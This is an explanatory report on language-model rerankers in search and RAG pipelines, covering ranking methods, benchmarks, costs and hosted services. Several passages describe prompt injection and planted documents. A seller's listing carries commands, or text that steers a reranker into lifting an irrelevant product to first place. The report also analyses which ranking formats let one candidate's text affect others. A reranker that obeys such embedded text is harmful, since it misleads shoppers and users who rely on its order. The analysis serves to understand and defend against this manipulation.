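# Language-model rerankers in search: how they are used and how far they trust the documents they rank

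## What a reranker does in a search pipeline

Most large search engines answer a query in two stages. A fast model or algorithm, the first-stage retriever, searches the whole collection and picks tens to thousands of candidate documents. A slower, more accurate model, the reranker, then reorders the candidates for the query. Its order determines which results a person sees first or, increasingly, which documents a language model reads before writing an answer. Many rerankers are now language models themselves. The term "LLM reranker" covers both general models prompted to rank documents and models trained specifically for ranking.

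Search systems ranked documents in stages long before they used language models as rerankers. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) traces the design back to the 1960s. Microsoft's search engine Bing had five stages by 2010, when Jan Pedersen presented them in a conference talk. The first kept pages that contained the query's words, the second gave those pages a simple word-based score, and the last three were machine-learned models.

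### Why the work comes in stages

The accurate models used as rerankers are too slow to run on every document in a large collection. A keyword engine looks up each query word in an index built beforehand, which takes tens of milliseconds even for a web-scale collection. An accurate ranking model has to process the query and a document together, so it cannot start until the query arrives, and its running time grows with every document it reads. Lin, Nogueira and Yates remark that running such a model over a million texts for each query is impractical even for Google.

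Rerankers differ greatly in speed, even on a shortlist. In *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025) timed rerankers on the same 148 queries, each with the top 100 documents from a keyword search. The fastest finished all the queries in 11.72 seconds. A small Llama model that wrote out an order for the documents took more than 53 minutes, over 20 seconds a query, and its rankings were slightly worse.

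Suppose a shopper searches an online shop with several million products for "plastic water bottle 24oz". The retriever searches all the products and returns 1,000. A reranker reads the best 100 of those and reorders them. The shop then shows the top ten, or passes five to a model that writes a recommendation. Real systems work in much the same way. *InfiniSearch* (2026), which searches text collections as large as those used to train language models, narrows its matches to 1,000 with one small model and reorders the top 100 with another.

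Rerankers usually receive between 50 and 1,000 candidates, according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), but those that need more compute often get fewer. *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that traces social-media claims to scientific papers. Two retrievers each pick 100 of 10,000 papers, and the system merges these into a list of 50, scores all 50 with a language model, and returns five. The pipeline in *WSDM Cup 2026 Multilingual Retrieval* (2026) starts with 2,000 candidates, keeps 1,000, and passes only the top 20 to its LLM reranker. Candidates from rank 21 down keep their order from the previous stage.

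### What each stage can see

Word-based retrieval counts words. Its standard formula, BM25, dates from the 1990s and adds up a contribution from every word t that the query and the document share:

BM25 = sum over shared words of idf(t) × tf × (k₁ + 1) / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and k₁ and b are tunable constants. The weight idf(t) is log((N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents and df is the number that contain the word. This weight is zero for a word that half of all documents contain and high for a rare word. Each additional occurrence of a word adds less to the score than the one before. With k₁ at 1.2 and a document of average length, a second occurrence raises the word's contribution by 37.5 percent, and further repetition cannot raise it past 2.2 times the contribution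 of a single occurrence.

BM25 is fast, but it matches words without regard to meaning. Lin, Nogueira and Yates give the example of a search for "tragic love story", which misses Shakespeare's "star-crossed lovers" because the two phrases share no words. In the shop, a listing for a "drinking flask, 0.7 litre" scores zero for the shopper's query, though the product may be exactly right.

Vector retrieval, also called dense retrieval, addresses that gap. Before anyone searches, a neural model turns each document into a long list of numbers, called a vector. When a query arrives, the model turns it into a vector too, and the engine looks for the documents whose vectors are closest. Texts with similar meanings tend to have nearby vectors even when their wording differs, so the engine may now find the flask. But the model compresses each document into one vector that is used for every future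 query, and this may lose a detail that matters to this shopper, such as a capacity of 24 ounces rather than 32.

Neither keyword search nor vector search is always better. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which off-the-shelf BM25 beat three popular vector retrievers. Some systems therefore run both and merge the lists. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026), which concerns papers on the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, does this and, after reranking, mixes some of the first-stage order back into the final list.

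A reranker can compare the query and a candidate directly. In a type of reranker called a cross-encoder, the two enter the model as a single sequence, so the words of each can affect how the model represents the words of the other. The model can match "24oz" in the query against the size in a product's title, which is not possible with precomputed vectors. In January 2019, Nogueira and Cho first applied BERT, a language model that Google had released three months earlier, to ranking in this way. They tested it on real questions from Bing's logs and scored each system by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage. BM25 scored 0.165, the best earlier neural system 0.281, and BERT 0.359.

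LLM rerankers build on the same advantage, whether they score candidates one at a time, compare a few, or order a whole list. The next section describes these methods.

### From a ranked list to a written answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system gives the question and the top documents to a language model, the generator, which uses the documents to write an answer. No person needs to see the ranked list. RAG is appealing, Tang and colleagues explain, because a model's knowledge stops updating when its training ends. Retrieval can supply yesterday's news or a client's files without retraining. In a fixed pipeline the designer decides when to search, but in newer agentic pipelines the model chooses whether to search, what to search for, and how often. One question from a person can therefore send several queries through the cascade.

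Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, built a small fixed pipeline for Amazon product search. The retriever supplies ten products, an LLM reranker orders them, the top five go to the generator, and the generator recommends three. Most of the reranker's influence comes from the cutoff after fifth place, because the generator never receives the lower-ranked products. Someone reading the recommendation can't skip a bad product and scroll through the rest of the ten, as they could on a results page.

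### Scoring an order with nDCG

The most common score for a graded ranking is nDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, derived it from two observations: a highly relevant document is worth more than a marginal one, and any document is worth less further down the list, because fewer users get that far. In the form now usual,

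DCG@k = g₁ / log₂ 2 + g₂ / log₂ 3 + … + gₖ / log₂ (k + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k / IDCG@k

where gᵢ is the gain, or value, of the document at rank i, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible order. (The 2002 version discounts slightly differently at the top.) The result lies between 0 and 1. Most ranking studies report nDCG@10, which covers the first ten results.

A public Amazon shopping dataset sorts products into four grades, which *eCeLLM* (2024) defines with examples. An Exact product meets every part of the query. A Substitute fails some part but could be used instead, a Complement goes with an Exact product, and an Irrelevant product misses something central. Yin and colleagues list the gains for these grades, in the same order, as 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.

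In this example, the five candidates for the plastic bottle are two Exact products (A and B), a steel bottle of the right size (Substitute), a bottle brush (Complement) and a plastic storage box (Irrelevant). The last column of the table shows what happens if the storage box's seller gets it moved to first place.

| Rank | Divisor | Before reranking | After good reranking | After the box is lifted |
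|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | Steel bottle (0.1) | Plastic bottle A (1) | Storage box (0) |
| 2 | 1.585 | Bottle brush (0.01) | Plastic bottle B (1) | Plastic bottle A (1) |
| 3 | 2.000 | Plastic bottle A (1) | Steel bottle (0.1) | Plastic bottle B (1) |
| 4 | 2.322 | Storage box (0) | Bottle brush (0.01) | Steel bottle (0.1) |
| 5 | 2.585 | Plastic bottle B (1) | Storage box (0) | Bottle brush (0.01) |
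| DCG | | 0.993 | 1.685 | 1.178 |
| nDCG | | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The list before reranking has a DCG of 0.1/1 + 0.01/1.585 + 1/2 + 0/2.322 + 1/2.585, or 0.993. The good order has a DCG of 1 + 0.631 + 0.050 + 0.004 + 0, or 1.685. This is the ideal DCG, so the good order has an nDCG of 1, and the list before reranking has an nDCG of 0.993/1.685, or 0.59. If the box is ranked first and the other four products stay in the good order, each one place lower, the DCG is 1.178 and the nDCG is 0.70.

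So the manipulated list still scores well above the unreranked list, although its first result is useless to the shopper. The damage is even harder to see in an average over many queries. If one query in a hundred falls from 1.00 to 0.70, the mean drops by only 0.003. For this reason, studies of manipulation usually also report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker gets the intended result, though the exact definition varies between studies.

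The ideal order in the formula includes every relevant document in the collection, even any that the retriever missed. If the "drinking flask" were a third Exact product and BM25 left it out, IDCG for the top five would rise to 2.178, and a perfect ordering of the five candidates would score only 0.77. As *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* points out, no reranker can recover what the first stage failed to find. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) deals with people who half remember an item and cannot name it. Its first stage had a recall of only 63 percent with 1,000 candidates, but the later stages still helped a good deal. A cross-encoder raised nDCG@10 from 0.234 to 0.311, and an LLM reranker with 72 billion parameters added a further 19 percent.

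Reranking can also make search results worse without an attack. Abdallah and colleagues wrote their 148 queries about material from after April 2025, so that it could not have been in most of the models' training data. BM25's order scored 0.464. The best reranker raised that to 0.627, but another, ListT5-base, lowered it to 0.115. Abdallah and colleagues suspect a mismatch between ListT5-base's training data and the new queries.

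### Instructions and documents in one stream

A prompted LLM reranker receives its instructions, the query and the candidate documents as one stream of text. Nothing in that stream forces the model to treat only the instructions as commands and the rest as material to judge, so the model can obey a sentence in a product description as if it were a command. Text in a document that a model obeys as an instruction, when it should treat it as data, is called prompt injection.

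The storage box might also have ranked first if its seller had written a page that contained no command but looked like a good match. Both kinds of page are planted documents, meaning ones that someone wrote or altered to win a high rank or steer an answer. The wider practice of shaping pages so that AI systems will pick them up is called generative engine optimisation, and Yin and colleagues note that it ranges from legitimate rewriting to prompt injection.

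Earlier web rankers used more than the page itself. Lin, Nogueira and Yates describe systems with hundreds of signals, including inbound links, spam scores and past users' clicks, many of which a page's author could not simply write into the page. A basic cross-encoder receives only the query and the candidate's text, with no separate information about who wrote that text or why. A shop can add other evidence, such as ratings and sales rank, which would make it harder for a seller to influence the ranking through wording alone. Still, much of what a reranker judges is text written by people who may gain from its decision.

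## How language models score and order candidates

Reranking methods differ in how many candidates the model reads at once. Pointwise methods give it one candidate, pairwise methods two, setwise methods a few, and listwise methods a whole list. This choice largely determines how often the system must run the model, and it also determines how much one candidate's text can affect the ranking of the others.

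### Scoring one candidate at a time

The cross-encoder that Nogueira and Cho built on BERT in 2019, usually known as monoBERT, reads a start marker, the query, a separator and the text of one candidate. BERT computes a vector for every position in this sequence. MonoBERT uses only the vector at the start marker, which can draw on every word of both texts. Peshevski, Blazhevski and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transformer-Based Rerankers with Synthetic Data and LLM-Based Supervision*, give a formula that amounts to

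score(q, d) = v · w

where v is that vector for query q and document d, and w is a list of weights that the model learned in training. The dot means that the model multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The system repeats this for each candidate and sorts the candidates by score.

MonoT5 (2020) scores documents using T5, a model that generates text. According to Abdallah and colleagues, the input labels the query and the document and ends with the cue "Relevant:", which T5 is trained to continue with "true" or "false". MonoT5 uses the probability of "true" as the document's score.

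A general language model can do something similar without any training in ranking. A pointwise prompt shows it the query and one candidate and asks whether the candidate answers the query, yes or no. The word the model would write is too coarse to sort by, so the system looks at the raw scores, called logits, that the model assigns to the two possible words:

score = e^(logit of "yes") / (e^(logit of "yes") + e^(logit of "no"))

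Suppose the model reads the listing for plastic bottle A and assigns logits of 2.0 to "yes" and 0.5 to "no". The score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. If the steel bottle gets 0.4 and 0.9, its score is 0.38 and it ranks lower. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) gives a variant in which the score is 1 + p(yes) if the model answers "yes" and 1 − p(no) if it answers "no". When p(yes) and p(no) add up to 1, both formulas produce the same order.

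Another pointwise method scores a document by the probability the model assigns to the query as a question about that document. Some newer prompts have the model grade the document from 0 to 3 instead of answering yes or no, and the system uses the average grade, weighted by each grade's probability, as the score.

All these methods score each candidate separately, so a score of 0.82 has to mean the same thing for every document. Qin and colleagues argue that such calibration is hard to achieve and unnecessary, since a ranking needs only relative order. They also point out that a system can't use these formulas if the model's provider returns text without probabilities, as was the case with GPT-4 when they wrote.

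### Comparing two candidates

Pairwise ranking prompting, the alternative that Qin and colleagues propose, shows the model the query and two passages and asks which is more relevant. Models may favour whichever passage comes first, so the system asks again with the passages swapped. A passage wins only if the model picks it both times, and otherwise the pair counts as a tie. Each candidate's score is then

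score = number of rivals it beats + 0.5 × number of rivals it ties with

A list of 100 candidates contains 4,950 pairs, so asking about each pair in both orders takes 9,900 model calls for a single query.

The sorting algorithm heapsort reduces this number. It arranges the candidates in a tree in which each one beats the two directly below it, so the best candidate is at the top. The program removes that candidate, puts one from the bottom of the tree in its place, and moves it down until every candidate again beats those directly below it. A tree of 100 candidates has seven levels, so each repair takes at most about a dozen comparisons. Most searches only need the top ten candidates, so the program can stop once it has removed ten. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports between 227 and 244 comparisons for 100 candidates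 with this method, which is under 500 calls even with two prompts per comparison.

Heapsort saves comparisons because, if A beats B and B beats C, it ranks A above C without comparing them. A language model might still prefer C to A, but the resulting loss in ranking quality seems small. On the 54 queries of TREC DL 2020, a standard web-search test, Qin and colleagues measured an nDCG@10 of 0.707 when comparing all pairs and 0.694 with heapsort, using a model with 20 billion parameters.

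Another, simpler procedure works up from the bottom of the list, comparing neighbours and swapping them when the model prefers the lower one. One pass can move the best candidate to the top, and ten passes give a top ten. This procedure scored 0.705, but it depends more on the starting order.

### Picking the best of a few

Setwise prompting shows the model a small set, often three candidates, and asks only for the most relevant one. This suits heapsort well because one call can pick the most relevant of a candidate and the two below it in the tree, which would take two pairwise comparisons. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 123 calls to find the top ten of 100 candidates this way.

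Larger sets require fewer comparisons but can reduce ranking quality. Using a different sorting procedure, Li and colleagues increased the set from three candidates to 20. Comparisons fell from 452 to 49 per query, while nDCG@10 fell only from 0.690 to 0.689. Quality dropped sharply with sets of 50 or 100. Their version for very large sets, which labels candidates with numbers, avoided this sharp drop and scored 0.676. In each of ten calls, it showed the model all the remaining candidates and removed the winner.

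Ranking all the candidates from a single choice of the best one works badly. In *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models*, Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026) asked models for the best of 100 passages, then ordered all 100 by their probability of being picked. The resulting order was hardly better than BM25's on many datasets and worse on some. The probabilities from a single choice may contain too little information about the other 99 passages.

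### Ordering a whole list

In listwise ranking, the model outputs the order directly. The best-known version is RankGPT, introduced in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023). *Comparative Analysis of Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) prints a common form of the RankGPT prompt. The prompt describes the model as an assistant that ranks passages by relevance, lists the passages, each with a bracketed number before it, and repeats the query. The model is then supposed to return the numbers in descending order of relevance, separated by greater-than signs, without explanation.

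The models of 2023 could not take in 100 passages at once, so RankGPT uses a sliding window. The model first orders the candidates at ranks 81 to 100. The window then moves up ten places, and the model orders ranks 71 to 90, which now include the best ten from the first window. This repeats until the model has ordered ranks 1 to 20, which takes nine calls in total. A document that BM25 ranked 97th can reach first place if the model places it in the top half of every window along the way.

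Because the output is free text rather than a score, models sometimes leave out passages, list one twice or refuse the task. Qin and colleagues tried the prompt on an open model with 20 billion parameters and got very few usable answers. When an answer is unusable, the system keeps the order it started with.

Newer models need windows less. In *Re³Rank* (2026), GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-6-luna each received all 50 candidates in a single call and returned the ten most useful. Replacing each passage with a single vector also shortens the input. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Leveraging Passage Embeddings for Efficient Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models*, cutting the delay by a factor of 4.5 and losing less than 2 percent of nDCG@10.

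| Method | Candidates per call | Work for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | 100 calls |
| Pairwise, all pairs in both orders | 2 | 9,900 calls |
| Pairwise with heapsort, top ten only | 2 | about 230 to 240 comparisons, up to two calls each |
| Setwise with heapsort, top ten only | 3 | about 125 calls |
| Listwise, window of 20, step of 10 | 20 | 9 calls |
| Listwise, whole list at once | 100 | 1 call |

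A call with 20 passages takes far more computation than a call with one, so the number of calls is a poor measure of the total. Peng and colleagues instead estimated how many arithmetic operations each method needs. Pointwise scoring gave the most quality per operation. With Flan-T5-large, the smallest model in their test, it scored 0.654 on the 43 queries of TREC DL 2019. Comparing all pairs scored 0.666 but took about 200 times as much computation.

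In their results, the pointwise yes-or-no score barely changed with larger versions of Flan-T5 (0.654, 0.650 and 0.644), while setwise heapsort rose from 0.670 to 0.693 and then 0.706. A system that can run a larger model may therefore rank better by having the model compare candidates.

### Training a ranker

Most rerankers draw on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of real search queries. According to Liu and colleagues, it has about 8.8 million passages and 800,000 queries, and people marked relevant passages for about 500,000 of them. The labels are binary, so two relevant passages get the same label even if one is better.

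A common way to train a cross-encoder on such labels is to give it one relevant document d⁺ and several irrelevant ones for the same query, and to minimise

loss = −log( e^score(q, d⁺) / sum over the whole group of e^score(q, d) )

The training loss falls when the relevant document's score rises above the others. The irrelevant documents should be hard ones that a retriever ranked highly, because a model learns little from rejecting an obviously off-topic page. A larger model can label the data if nobody else has. Peshevski and colleagues used a language model to write queries for medical passages, then a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge which retrieved passages were relevant.

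Training a small model to reproduce a larger one's judgments is known as distillation. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* took 10,000 MS MARCO queries with 20 passages each and had ChatGPT order the passages. A cross-encoder with 435 million parameters then learned to reproduce the order, with a penalty of

log(1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

for each pair in which ChatGPT ranked passage i above passage j, where s is the small model's score. The penalty is large when the small model has the pair the wrong way round. On eight datasets from BEIR, a benchmark that covers many subjects, the student averaged 0.530. The same architecture trained on the human MS MARCO labels scored 0.426, and ChatGPT itself only 0.494. The paper suggests that the student beat its teacher because its rankings are more stable.

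RankVicuna and RankZephyr, both with 7 billion parameters, apply distillation to listwise ranking. RankVicuna learned from GPT-3.5's rankings, with the input shuffled so that the model would not rely on position, and RankZephyr learned from GPT-4's. In the tables of Abdallah and colleagues, RankVicuna scores slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on TREC DL 2019 (0.672 against 0.658), and RankZephyr comes close to GPT-4 (0.742 against 0.756).

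Since 2025, researchers have also trained rerankers that write out their reasoning before answering. Rank1, a pointwise model, learned by imitation from 635,000 examples of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 judging MS MARCO passages (*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, 2026). Rank-R1, a setwise model, learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. ReasonRank, a listwise model, learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. *LARF* (2026) lists several later systems trained with rewards for the final ranking, the reasoning or consistency with rules.

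Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, describe one such recipe in full. Their model reads a query and ten passages, reasons, and lists the passages it considers relevant. It earns 0.5 for putting the answer in the right format, plus a score between 0 and 1 for the answer's accuracy:

F₂ = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

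Precision is the share of listed passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the model listed. The formula favours recall. A model that lists every relevant passage and an equal number of irrelevant ones scores 0.83, while one that lists only relevant passages but misses half of them scores 0.56.

### Accuracy and cost compared

Ebrahimi and colleagues published one of the broadest recent comparisons in November 2026. Every method reranked the same 100 BM25 candidates. The table shows each method's average nDCG@10 over two web-search datasets (TREC DL 2019 and 2020) and over six datasets from BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions on subjects such as biology and programming that take some reasoning to match to a document. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities, not text.

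| Reranker | Format | Web search | BRIGHT | Seconds per query | Dollars per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BM25 order) | – | 0.49 | 0.16 | – | – |
| MiniLM-L6 cross-encoder | pointwise | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.13 | own GPU |
| monoT5-3B | pointwise | 0.71 | 0.13 | 4.56 | own GPU |
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | pointwise | 0.67 | 0.18 | 1.88 | own GPU |
| Flan-T5-large | setwise | 0.64 | 0.12 | 7.16 | own GPU |
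| RankZephyr-7B | listwise | 0.72 | 0.20 | 21.65 | own GPU |
| Jev, grades 0 to 3 | pointwise | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, grades 0 to 3 | pointwise | 0.72 | 0.29 | 16.87 | 10.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one choice from 100 | setwise | 0.51 | 0.17 | 1.61 | 5.37 |

For ordinary web search, the small MiniLM cross-encoder comes within about 0.02 of the best result and takes only an eighth of a second. The times are only roughly comparable, because some models ran on a local GPU and others over the internet. MiniLM, monoT5 and RankZephyr also have an advantage on the web-search tests because they were trained on data from MS MARCO, the collection those tests draw on. On BRIGHT, MiniLM and monoT5 make BM25's order worse, and GPT-4o-mini, a general model from 2024, does far better than any of the specialised rerankers.

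Language models may score well on old benchmarks partly because their training data included the queries and answers. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* tested this with 21 questions about events after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 scored 0.905 and monoT5-3B scored 0.846, so GPT-4's lead did not depend on memorized answers, though 21 questions is a very small sample.

The 148 newer queries of Abdallah and colleagues give a less clear result. RankZephyr scored highest at 0.627, but RankLLaMA-13B, a pointwise model, was close behind at 0.619. The much smaller monoT5-base reached 0.579 in under a second per query. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that listwise methods handle new material best, because their scores fell by an average of 8 percent from the older benchmarks, compared with 12 percent for pointwise and 15 percent for pairwise methods. That conclusion seems too strong, because the top two models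 are almost level and the model whose performance collapsed on these queries, ListT5-base, is also listwise. A test like this also becomes less useful over time, since its queries concern events from 2025, which newer models may well have seen in training.

### Whether reasoning pays for itself

Reasoning is slow because the model may write hundreds of words before each decision. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) measured this on 10,511 pairs of products. Two general reasoning models, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.5-27B, took 3.4 and 11.8 seconds per call. The trained reranker, with 8 billion parameters, needed two scores of about 26 milliseconds each to decide a pair, and it reproduced most of the larger models' preferences. Without writing out its reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B took 224 milliseconds, so most of the delay came from the reasoning text rather than the model's size.

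The evidence that reasoning helps is stronger on hard questions, but still mixed. In *InsertRank*, Seetharaman, Dhole and Bansal (2025) used several general models as listwise rerankers on all of BRIGHT. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, averaged 0.372, and GPT-4o, which does not, averaged 0.368. But both models were given queries that GPT-4 had already expanded with its own reasoning. The expansion alone raised BM25's score from 0.148 to 0.265, so some of the benefit of reasoning may have come before reranking. Rank1 and Rank-R1 have lower published scores, 0.294 and 0.205, but Seetharaman and colleagues took those from other papers and did not rerun the models under the same conditions.

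*Rerank Before You Reason* (2026) tested the effect of reasoning more cleanly, by varying its amount within the same model. Two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, reranked 10, 20 or 50 documents with low or medium reasoning effort. More effort improved the rankings of both, and the smaller model gained more, especially on the longer lists.

For a shop that ranks bottles, a trained model that scores without reasoning seems the better choice. Reasoning is easier to justify when the questions are difficult and the user can wait, or when the available model is small.

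### How the input order changes the result

A good reranker should return the same ranking whatever order the candidates arrive in, but the output of early listwise rerankers depended heavily on that order. In *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, GPT-3.5 scored 0.658 on TREC DL 2019 when it received the candidates in BM25's order, 0.328 when that order was reversed, and 0.252 when the order was random. BM25 itself scored 0.506.

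The starting order affects the final ranking for at least two reasons. When the model gives an unusable answer, the starting order stays in place, which does little harm if BM25 produced it but a lot if it is random. With a sliding window, a relevant document that starts near the bottom must do well in up to nine windows in a row to reach the top, and one bad judgment leaves it lower down.

The starting order hardly affects pairwise ranking when the model compares every pair of documents. When Qin and colleagues reversed that order, nDCG@10 went from 0.7242 to 0.7240. With their procedure of ten passes over neighbouring pairs, the same reversal lowered nDCG@10 from 0.727 to 0.648.

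Newer models are less sensitive to the order in which they receive the candidates, but it still affects them. Li and colleagues reversed or shuffled the candidates for three open models, and all three did worse. The largest loss, 0.131, came from Llama-3.1-8B with the order reversed. Five runs under identical settings gave the same scores, so repeating a run would not have revealed the problem. Seetharaman and colleagues found that shuffling lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 0.334 to 0.285 on BRIGHT, but on a medical benchmark the model scored slightly higher with the candidates shuffled.

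A document's relevance can also depend on the other documents in the input. Huang and colleagues give the example of a question about the role of sea otters in kelp forests. A passage on the damage sea urchins do to kelp looks irrelevant on its own, but it becomes part of the answer when another passage explains that otters eat urchins.

To measure such effects, they took one relevant document per query and had their reranker judge it 30 times in a group of ten. The variance of the verdicts was 0.062 when the group stayed the same, 0.103 when they shuffled its order, and 0.113 when they also replaced the other nine documents. By this rough estimate, order explains about 36 percent of the variation, the choice of the other documents explains about 9 percent, and the rest is randomness in the model's output.

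The usual remedy is to rank the candidates in several different orders and combine the results. Li and colleagues merged two runs, one from BM25's order and one from shuffled input. One of their two merging rules gives each document

1 / (60 + rank in the first run) + 1 / (60 + rank in the second run)

Under this rule, a document ranked third in one list and fourth in the other scores 0.0315 and places above one ranked first and ninth, which scores 0.0309. Merging the lists improved nDCG@10 for all three models but took twice as much computation.

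Huang and colleagues go further and have the model judge 100 random groups of ten, so that each of the 100 candidates appears about ten times. A candidate's score is

(1 + times judged relevant) / (2 + times shown)

A document that the model accepts in seven of ten groups scores 8/12, or 0.67. A refined version, which uses later calls on the more promising candidates, improved on the baselines by 15 to 25 percent on BRIGHT. But 100 calls to a model that reasons each time is a lot of computation for one search.

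### What a candidate can influence

In pointwise ranking, a candidate's text can affect only its own score. Rewording the listing for the storage box in the earlier example doesn't change plastic bottle A's score. The box can still take first place by getting a higher score, which may be all the seller wants. The protection also depends on how a system makes its calls. Ebrahimi and colleagues put 20 passages into each request to Jev and asked for a separate score for each one. This format is nominally pointwise, but the passages could affect each other's scores because they share an input.

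In pairwise ranking, the box's text can affect only the comparisons that include the box. If the system compares all pairs, the box appears in 198 of the 9,900 calls and has to win almost all of them to come first. Sorting requires fewer wins. When the box beats the steel bottle, heapsort also treats it as better than everything the steel bottle has beaten, without comparing them directly. A candidate at the bottom of heapsort's tree can reach the top by winning about a dozen pairwise comparisons, or about six setwise calls with three candidates each.

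In setwise and listwise ranking, the model reads the box's text while it judges the rival products. In a setwise call, the text could steer the choice towards another product from the same seller. In a listwise call, it could affect the whole order, including the order of two bottles unrelated to the box. It could also make the output unusable, so that the system falls back on the first-stage ranking. A later section covers experiments on how often such attempts succeed. Averaging over shuffled orders removes an advantage that comes from a document's position in the list, but it does little against text that works from any position.

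A document that starts low on the list and keeps moving up appears in the most sliding windows. A candidate that BM25 puts at rank 5 appears only in the last of the nine windows, while one that starts at rank 95 and makes the top half each time appears in all nine and shares a window with every other candidate at least once.

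## Where rerankers are deployed and who writes the text they read

The same reranker may rank listings written by sellers, who have an obvious reason to push them up the results, and staff handbook pages updated by employees, who usually don't. The risk therefore depends on who can write the documents, what other evidence the system uses, and what the operator does with the scores, as well as on the choice of model.

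### Who can write the documents

| Collection | Who can add or change text | What a high rank could bring the writer | Evidence the writer does not fully control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook, product manuals | Employees | Usually nothing | Document owner, approval date |
| Support tickets, shared mailboxes | Employees and any customer who writes in | A refund or a faster reply | Account history |
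| Job applications | Applicants | An interview | References, test results |
| Shop catalogue | Sellers | Sales | Purchases, returns, ratings |
| Social platform | Registered users | Attention, visits to a website | Clicks, saves, other users' labels |
| Open web | Anyone | Visits, sales, influence over an AI's answer | Links, clicks, spam checks |

A private collection can still contain text from outside the company that controls it. Microsoft's transparency note for Azure AI Search, a cloud search service, describes a support desk that uses a language model to summarise each part of a long ticket while building the search index. Searches then use the summaries instead of the original text, much of which came from customers' messages.

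For a single question, Azure's multi-query search, which Microsoft calls agentic retrieval, can search a company's own index, its SharePoint files and public web data, then merge the results. A page from an unknown website may therefore reach the generator alongside an official policy.

### Two hosted services: Cohere and Voyage

Many companies rent a reranker from a supplier, sending it a query and a list of candidate documents and receiving a score for each document. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, released its current model family, Rerank 5, on 21 October 2026. The Pro version has about 2 billion parameters and the Fast version about 500 million. The query and one document together can be up to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The models score each document from 0 to 1.

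A single request can contain up to 10,000 documents, according to Cohere's *Best Practices for using Rerank*. By default, Rerank 5 reads only the first 4,096 tokens of each, so anything the writer puts after that point doesn't affect the document's ranking.

Rerank 5 accepts only text, so a customer with structured records, such as products in a database, has to convert each record into labeled lines of text. One of Cohere's examples is a repair guide with labels for title, author, date and content. The reranker receives the author's name as text and can't check it. The name is evidence about the source if a shop fills it in from its own records, but if the seller types it, it is no more reliable than the rest of the listing.

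Voyage AI, owned by the database company MongoDB, offers a reranker that takes instructions. MongoDB announced rerank-2.5 and a smaller version in August 2025, and Voyage AI's *Rerankers* still recommended them in mid-2026. A request can contain up to 1,000 documents and 600,000 tokens in total. The query counts once for every document, so with 1,000 documents and a 100-token query, the documents can average at most 500 tokens each.

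The customer writes an instruction in plain language before or after the query. MongoDB's *rerank-2.5 and rerank-2.5-lite* (2025) gives the example of a legal search tool with a standing instruction to retrieve regulations and statutes, not court cases. In another example, the customer explains that the application is about cars, so "Jaguar" means the brand and not the animal.

In tests by MongoDB, which sells rerank-2.5, instructions raised the model's accuracy by an average of 8.13 percent on 24 datasets built to test this feature, and by 11.48 percent on three datasets from real applications. MongoDB also reported a lead over Cohere's Rerank 3.5, but Cohere has since released two newer generations.

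Rerank 5 does not support such instructions, so customers cannot change how it judges relevance. Cohere lists this as a known limitation. It matters less in practice because a query can contain its own conditions. For example, a shopper can specify size and material by typing "plastic water bottle 24oz, not steel". Pinecone, a search company that offers Cohere's earlier Rerank 4 Fast, describes that model as better than its predecessor at queries with explicit or implicit constraints. An instruction is more useful for a rule that applies to every search, such as the preference for statutes.

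An operator could also instruct the reranker to rank trusted sources first, such as manufacturers' own pages. But the reranker would have to identify those pages from their text, and a reseller can write like a manufacturer. The instruction works better if the operator also supplies a field that sellers can't edit.

### Reranking inside cloud search services

Azure AI Search has a built-in reranker, the semantic ranker, which Microsoft describes in *Semantic ranking in Azure AI Search*. The service takes the top 50 results from keyword or vector search and collects text from the title, keyword and content fields the customer has chosen. It trims long text, uses one model to extract the parts that best match the query, and uses another to score the result from 0 to 4.

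A grade of 4 means that the document answers the question completely, even if it also contains unrelated text. A 2 means that it answers only part of the question, and a 0 means that it is irrelevant. The grades don't depend on whether the answer is true or who wrote it. Microsoft adapted the models from Bing, and customers can't adjust them.

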